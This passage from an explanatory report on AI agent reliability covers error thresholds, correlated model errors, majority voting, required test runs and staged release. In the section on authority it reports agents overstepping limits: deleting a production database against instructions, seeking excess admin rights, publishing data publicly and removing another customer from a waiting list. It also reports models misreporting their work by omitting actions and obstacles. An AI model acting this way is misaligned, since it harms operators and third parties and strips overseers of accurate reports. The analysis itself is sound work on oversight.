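Setting the limit according to the severity of the failure also works well for agents. An operator could tolerate a clumsy email in one task out of 50 but a wrong payment in only one out of 10,000, and measure the two rates separately.

The usual ways of showing that a system meets its limit carry over less well, because they assume several things that are rarely true of agents:

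- Engineers know most of the ways the system can fail. The US nuclear regulator models thousands of possible failures in a reactor, but an agent with a command line can do almost anything the computer permits.
- The system behaves the same way each time. Rabanser and colleagues note that flight-critical software must run deterministically, while most agents draw their next token at random.
- Backups fail independently. Copies of one model often do not.
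- Someone records how much the system is used. Airlines log flight hours, but Pan and colleagues point out that AI incident reports usually lack such a figure. Ten deleted databases could come from 10,000 tasks or 10 billion.
- The system stays the same. A new model or prompt can make earlier evidence invalid.

Operators can make some of these assumptions closer to true. If an agent's only tool issues refunds of up to $50, the list of possible failures is short and each has a known maximum cost. Even then, showing a failure rate of one in a billion by testing alone would take an impractical number of runs.

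### Positions on how much reliability is enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers should show reliability separately from capability, and that agents with more autonomy should meet a higher standard. A person can discard an agent's bad suggestions, but when the agent acts alone, every error takes effect. The researchers found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. They also point to agents that did well in internal assessments and then failed in use, including a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

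The argument holds only if an agent's accuracy does not already determine how its failures are distributed and how severe they are. This is true at the accuracy agents now reach on realistic work. The argument also doesn't specify a standard, so an operator still needs something like the cost threshold to choose one.

Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's work on self-driving, says that each further "nine" of reliability takes about as much work as the last. A success rate of 90% has one nine, 99% has two and 99.9% has three, so each added nine removes 90% of the remaining errors. An error rate e corresponds to −log₁₀(e) nines. The $20 case above needs 0.56 nines and the $1,000 case needs 2.26, so an agent just reliable enough for the $20 case is 1.7 nines short of the $1,000 case. By Karpathy's rule, closing that gap takes about 1.7 times as much work as getting from 0% to 90%.

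The rule is plausible because the errors that remain after each round of work are rarer and more varied, so they take longer to find and fixing one removes a smaller share of failures. The rule assumes that no single improvement removes many kinds of rare error at once. Reasoning training may be a counterexample, but in the earlier mathematics experiment, the model's chance of failing on a second attempt after one success fell only from 18% to 5%, little more than half a nine. Equal work also need not take equal time, because developers can put more people and computing power into each stage.

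An agent that fails one time in ten is already useful to many users when errors do little harm and are easy to notice, as when a programmer asks for a first draft of some code and has tests that will catch most mistakes. Anthropic reports that customers on its team and enterprise plans who let the classifier approve commands complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code). Some of that difference may be because heavier users are more likely to turn the feature on.

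The case for such use depends on people noticing errors while they are still cheap to correct. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet might cost $20 to correct on the day, but $1,000 once a manager has made a decision based on it. If nobody notices it until then, the threshold falls from 28% to 0.56%. Using a better model does not necessarily help, because in the Microsoft Research test of repeated document edits, the best models' errors tended to be harder to notice than those of weaker models.

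The most optimistic position is that greater capability will make agents more reliable. Some evidence from practice suggests that the two improve together. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of the company's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

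This position assumes that the most harmful failures become rarer as fast as the common ones do. Suppose an agent fails 10% of its tasks. Most failures cost $20, but in 0.1% of tasks it destroys something worth $100,000, so its average loss is about $102 per task. If a better model cuts the total failure rate to 1% but destroys things just as often, the average loss falls by less than 2%, to about $100.

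People who defend imperfect agents and people who demand higher reliability can both be right if one group is thinking of errors that cost $20 and the other of errors that cost $1,000. People also disagree about whether greater capability brings reliability. That is a factual question, but average scores can do little to settle it because rare harmful failures barely affect them.

### Failing at a task and exceeding one's authority

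Some of the most harmful failures happen when an agent does something it has no permission to do. An agent can do this whether or not it completes the task, and it can also fail at the task while staying within its permissions. The table shows four possible outcomes for an agent that must speed up a slow database search but may change only a test copy of the database.

| | Stays within its authority | Exceeds its authority |
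|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Finds a fix on the test copy and reports it | Speeds up the search by changing the live database |
| Fails | Finds no fix and says so | Deletes the live database while looking for one |

A success rate counts every completed task, including those in which the agent did something it wasn't permitted to do. An agent that changes the live database without permission in 5% of tasks could still have a success rate of 99%.

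An agent can raise its success rate by exceeding its authority, because a forbidden route is sometimes the only one that works. Anthropic gives examples from its staff's use of Claude Code. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another session, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. That role would have provided the billing access but also created a serious security risk. The classifier blocked both actions.

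Pan and colleagues likewise place failures of conduct at a separate level from errors in an agent's working loop, such as choosing the wrong tool or retrying endlessly. They cite experiments in which some hierarchies of agents completed more tasks but also broke authorisation rules more often as tasks passed through more layers of delegation.

In 2025 an AI assistant from Replit, a company that makes programming tools, deleted a production database, the live database that a business depends on. Rabanser and colleagues report that the assistant had been instructed not to do this. If it had carried out 9,999 other commands properly, its success rate would have been 99.99%, but the database's owner could not have learned from that figure whether the assistant would obey a ban.

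Evaluators measuring how often an agent exceeds its authority need to count the tasks in which doing so would have helped. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one task out of 1,000, and breaking the rule would have helped in only ten of them. Its violation rate is 0.1% across all tasks but 10% across those ten. An operator who moves the agent to work where breaking rules would help more often should expect many more violations.

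The cost threshold formula works only if the agent stays within its authority, because to estimate L, the operator has to know which actions the agent might take. If an agent permitted to issue refunds of up to $50 can find a way to change the customer database, the largest possible loss is no longer $50.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI dropped the model's planned October launch after internal tests in which it tended to go beyond the scope of its tasks without checking back. In some tests, it also did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reports its work.

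The same model was better at finishing difficult work. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it showed less "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, and OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. The trade-off makes sense, since an agent that keeps trying after a refusal or an error message will find more forbidden routes than one that stops. The decision to pause the release shows that OpenAI judged whether the model stayed within its authority separately from whether it finished tasks, but the press accounts don't give rates for how often it overstepped.

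A more capable agent can also do more harm when it oversteps. If the possible loss grows tenfold, the tolerable error rate falls to a tenth of what it was. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the already released GPT-6 Astra says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains.

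OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

Incomplete reports weaken review because many reviewers start from the agent's own summary. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 90% of errors, but incomplete reports hide 30% of the errors the reviewer would have caught. The catch rate then drops to 63%. If 5% of actions contain an error and each missed error costs $1,000, the expected cost of missed errors rises from $5 to $18.50 per action.

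Early reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra are also mixed. thezvi describes it as very intelligent but poor at working out what the user wanted, and says that "mission creep", or doing more than the task called for, is common. He bases this on his own use and on comments he collected, which are not a representative sample. He also quotes results from the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which the model scored 37.6% on the alignment part of a test of professional work, compared with 9.3% for the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked permission before acting. Whether a model stays within its limits may therefore depend on the kind of work.

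### How much autonomy users grant

Users of coding agents give up step-by-step approval as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets an interruption.)

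Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Watching works well when an error unfolds slowly or someone can undo it, but it doesn't help when a single command deletes a database in a second.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

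Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If human involvement and irreversibility were unrelated, about 0.2% of the calls, or about 2,200, would have been irreversible with no person involved. The true number may be lower, since customers have good reason to supervise irreversible actions more closely. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether a person reviewed the work later.

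People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. Under the cost threshold, complex tasks would need more human involvement than simple ones if their errors are more frequent and more serious. Anthropic suggests that people may be less involved in complex tasks because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and because these tasks may come from more experienced users.

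By August, many people had stopped reviewing individual commands. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 25% figure can't be compared with the February study's share of sessions without manual approval to show a trend, because the two measure different things. In another analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic found that people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. At that level of use, few people could study every request closely.

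On 14 August, Anthropic began making the automatic classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Under this setting, a program rather than a person checks most of the agent's commands, so they are unreviewed actions in the sense used here. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, as the threshold implies they should when L is large.

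The February study concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of nearly five hours, while even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, since one measures human working time and the other the agent's running time. A 50% success rate would also fall short of even the $20 threshold, and the length of task an agent completes 99% of the time is far shorter than five hours. Some of the apparent caution may therefore be a sensible response to how often agents still fail.

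## Building a dependable system and showing that it is one

A system can be more reliable than the model inside it. Computer memory sometimes flips a bit, but error-correcting codes correct these errors, so programs can treat the memory as perfect. A system built around a language model can similarly compare several answers, reject suspicious ones and limit the harm from the errors that remain.

### Majority voting

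Suppose a model answers a question three times, each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the system takes the majority answer. In the worst case, all wrong answers are the same, so the system fails whenever at least two are wrong. Exactly two can be wrong in three ways, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.009. All three are wrong with probability 0.001. The total is 3 × 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.028, so voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

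A majority vote over three independent attempts, each with error rate e, fails with probability 3e² − 2e³. Voting increases the error rate if the model is usually wrong, for example from 60% to 64.8%.

If all three attempts always make the same error, the vote is wrong exactly as often as a single attempt, and the error rate stays at 10%. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a formula for cases in between:

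E(N) = ρe + (1 − ρ)V(N)

Here ρ is the share of cases in which all N attempts succeed or fail together, and V(N) is the failure rate of a vote among N independent attempts. More votes can bring V(N) close to zero, but they don't reduce the shared failure rate, ρe. The next table applies the formula to a model with a 10% error rate.

| Share of cases with a common outcome (ρ) | Three votes | Unlimited votes |
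|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 5.7% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 8.6% | 8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Voting therefore helps agent A from the earlier example, whose failures are random, but not agent B, which always fails the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least twice in three attempts on 63.6% of ShellBench tasks, barely more than its 62.5% accuracy. Even that small gain requires the system to recognise which results agree, which is easy for numbers but hard for reports. The vote also has to happen before the agent carries out an action, or it may issue the same refund three times.

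### How often models make the same mistake

Different models still make many of the same errors, although using them together should reduce the overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

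Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. To show what this costs, the researchers use a formula for the effective number of judges:

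n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, little better than the average judge's 92%. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the majority vote did worse than the average judge (68% compared with 71%).

A vote can also be less accurate than its best member because weaker models can outvote a stronger one. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

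*When Does Combining Language Models Help* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. Every model failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no method that picks one of the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. Across 455 groups of three models, the majority vote scored on average 2 points below the group's best member on an easier set of questions and 10 points below on a harder set.

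Combining different models worked better when they were about equally good. Chen found that errors correlated at 0.42 between different models of similar quality and at 0.80 between repeated samples from the best one. A vote among three different models beat a vote among three samples by 2.7 points on average, but the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant on another test.

When many models miss the same question, the test is sometimes at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly, some of which were flawed. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), there were six cases where four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Two were grading mistakes, but in the other four the models had made the same real error. In one of these, they all gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

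People may be more independent checkers than models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people in a crowd.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can greatly reduce errors when they are mostly random. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Without voting, if the model got 99.9% of moves right and could not correct mistakes, it would have practically no chance of finishing.

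The researchers divided the task into single moves and made a new model call for each one. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the next prompt. No prompt contained a long history, so earlier text could not interfere with the model's answer.

For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. A short argument shows how well this works. Suppose an answer is right with probability p, all wrong answers are the same, and the system requires a lead of k votes. Any sequence of votes that the right answer wins has a mirror image in which right and wrong change places. The winning sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The chance that the right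 answer wins is therefore

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

The next table assumes an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per answer, roughly what the researchers measured for answers of normal length.

| Required lead | Wrong moves after voting | Chance of no error in the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | about 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the lead makes errors about 1,000 times rarer, so the required lead grows very slowly as the task gets longer. At this error rate, a task 1,000 times longer would need a lead of only four votes for a 95% chance of success.

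A task of s steps takes about sk / (2p − 1) model calls on average, where p is the chance that a call gives the right move and k is the lead an answer needs to win. Here that is a little over three calls per move, or about 3.2 million in total. A model that got one move in ten wrong would need a lead of eight and about ten calls per move. Even a perfect model would need about a million calls, so the price per call matters. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that using a cheap model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

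The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. They were too rare to affect the average much, but discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

### Which work resembles the million-step task

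The researchers had arguably already done the hardest part, because they supplied a known procedure and the puzzle divides naturally into small steps with one right answer each. They acknowledge this, and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not devise one. They also state the main condition for success, which is that the right answer must be more likely than any wrong one at every step.

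Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that a few steps broke that condition in checker jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of pieces change places. They again supplied the strategy and collected votes on each move. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces a side, which take 143 moves, but only 16% with 12 a side, which take 168. The model was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few, and extra votes on those only confirmed the mistake.

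To fix this, they have the model predict eight moves ahead when the votes disagree, and they combine predictions that started from different positions. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 pieces a side. The hard moves also differed a lot between models, so a second model might help more here than on the exam questions above.

Office work resembles the million-step task when it has a fixed procedure, each step needs little context, and two answers are easy to compare. Examples are copying policy numbers from a million scanned letters and assigning each invoice an expense code from a fixed list. Errors in such work may still be less random than in the puzzle, because a smudged digit can mislead every attempt in the same way. Writing a strategy or finding the cause of a software fault resembles the puzzle much less, because the worker has to discover the steps along the way.

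### Automatic checks and ordinary code

An automatic check can reject a bad result before it takes effect. In the million-step experiment, a length limit that took little compute to apply removed answers that were about 100 times as likely to be wrong as the rest. Checks are stronger when they have their own way to establish what is correct. For example, a program can test whether a ledger balances or whether an invoice matches an order without relying on the model.

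A second language model is a weaker check. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself. When a judge and the model it was grading gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it as correct. In the chemistry example, a judge that also calculated energy per mole would have approved the answer, while a program that compared the units would have rejected it.

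Ordinary code should handle exact operations such as adding, sorting and copying in place of the model. For example, the short program for the Tower of Hanoi can list all the moves for 20 disks almost instantly, without the three million model calls. In the Mac benchmark described earlier, giving Claude Opus 4.6 a command line and a library of ready-made skills nearly doubled its pass rate, though not all of that gain comes from exact operations.

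Code does not help if the model gives it the wrong input or uses it badly. In Microsoft Research's test of repeated document edits, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with tools for running code than without them. The safest design lets the program read the original data directly, so the model chooses the operation but never retypes the numbers.

### Undo, spending limits and human approval

Undo and spending limits reduce the harm from each error, though they don't make errors rarer. Pan and colleagues recommend reversible operations and narrow permissions, enforced by software that the agent cannot change. They base this on engineering principles, not on measured reductions in losses. Undo could apply widely, since only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's study of business customers appeared irreversible.

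A spending limit lowers the success rate at which it becomes cheaper to let an agent act without review. If a review costs $5 and catches 90% of errors, and the agent can lose at most $50 per action, skipping the review is cheaper once the agent succeeds more than 88.9% of the time. The limit has to cover totals as well as single actions, because a shared flaw that affects 10,000 refunds in a day could lose $500,000 even with a $50 limit on each.

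Undo does not work when an action affects someone outside the system. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. A spending limit would not have stopped it either, because removing a name may cost the user nothing.

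Human approval is the remaining safeguard for such steps, and it works better when requests are rare. In Anthropic's experiment, testers became less careful as they received more requests. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would make 1,000 requests if every action needed approval, but about eight if only irreversible ones did. A person would have time to read eight requests properly, though no study cited here measures how many more errors people would then catch.

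This arrangement depends on recognising irreversible actions in advance. A rule based only on the type of operation might classify the waiting-list change as a routine edit. Sorting actions by whom they affect, as well as by whether the software can undo them, would catch more of these cases.

### How many clean runs it takes

Even a well-designed system needs evidence that it works. If its true error rate is e, the chance that it completes n independent runs without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of e that makes this chance 5%:

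(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is almost exactly −e, so

e ≈ 3/n

The last column of the next table uses the $1.10 that one attempt by GPT-6 Astra cost on ShellBench.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $330 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $330,000 |
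| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $3.3 billion |

In the earlier example, where each error costs $1,000 and the threshold is 0.56%, about 540 runs without an error are enough. If each error costs $100,000, it takes about 54,000.

A system has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 completes 3,000 runs without an error only 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 does so 74% of the time. The test is still useful after a single error, but the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 then takes about 4,700 runs.

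The grading must also be accurate enough to detect the errors. On ShellBench, people disagreed with about 6% of the passes the automatic judge gave on single criteria. At that rate, 180 of 3,000 runs that the judge passed on a single criterion could be failures.

### Why a clean record can mislead

The 3/n rule assumes that test runs are like real use, that the system stays the same, and that the runs are independent, but all three assumptions often fail.

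An agent can fail more often in real use than in testing if real use includes more hard cases. Suppose it fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 5% of requests involving a customer with two accounts. If the two-account requests make up 1% of the test, the overall error rate is about 0.15%. If they make up 10% of real use, the same agent's error rate is 0.59%, about four times as high.

Changes to a system can invalidate earlier evidence, so Pan and colleagues advise operators to document each change and retest the parts it affects. For a target failure rate of 1 in 100,000, each new version of the model could require another 300,000 test runs, and the developer may release the next version before the operator finishes them.

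Repeated runs of the same task add less evidence than runs of different tasks. GPT-6 Astra's results on ShellBench imply a correlation of about 0.63 between two attempts at one task. With that correlation, a test of 3,000 runs, with 30 attempts at each of 100 tasks, is worth only about 160 independent runs by the formula for the effective number of judges. If every run succeeds, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 1.9%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent runs would give. These estimates are rough, because the correlation may differ for a system that almost never fails.

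### Staged release

A staged release gathers evidence from real work while people still check the agent's actions. At first, the agent proposes actions and a person approves each one. When the record for one type of task is long enough, the agent may do those tasks without approval, within limits, and people review a sample afterwards. The operator requires approval again if errors appear or the model changes.

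Each type of task needs its own record, because success at one is weak evidence of success at another. The next table shows how long a hypothetical customer-service agent would need to build up 3,000 clean runs.

| Type of task | Requests per day | Time to 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an address | 200 | 15 days |
| Refunding up to $50 | 20 | 5 months |
| Deleting an account | 1 | 8 years |

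Within weeks, the agent could start changing addresses without a person's approval. Its developer would replace the model long before it had the record needed to delete accounts without approval, so the operator would have to keep a person approving deletions or make them reversible, for example by keeping the data for 30 days.

How much a clean record shows depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. After 3,000 approvals without a known error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.11% if reviewers catch 90% of errors, but about 0.74% if they catch 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. An operator can measure the catch rate by planting a few known errors among the requests.

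### Government guidance in 2026

Government guidance now recommends a similar approach, though mainly for security reasons. On 1 May 2026, six cyber security and intelligence agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). ASD's summary (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents step by step, limit them to low-risk tasks, strictly control their privileges, monitor them continuously and maintain human oversight. According to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, autonomy should grow only as security controls mature, and people should keep meaningful oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions.

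Technical standards are less settled. Pan and colleagues describe a draft evaluation method from NIST, the US standards institute, with four stages: state the objectives, build tests suited to the context, take the measurements, and question the evidence. The method starts from the system's purpose, which addresses the problem of tests that do not resemble real use.

The recommendations listed in the announcement by CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, include no maximum error rate and no minimum number of test runs, so an operator who follows them still has to choose both for each type of task. It is best to write them down before the trial starts, because someone who has already seen the results will be tempted to set a target that the agent has met.
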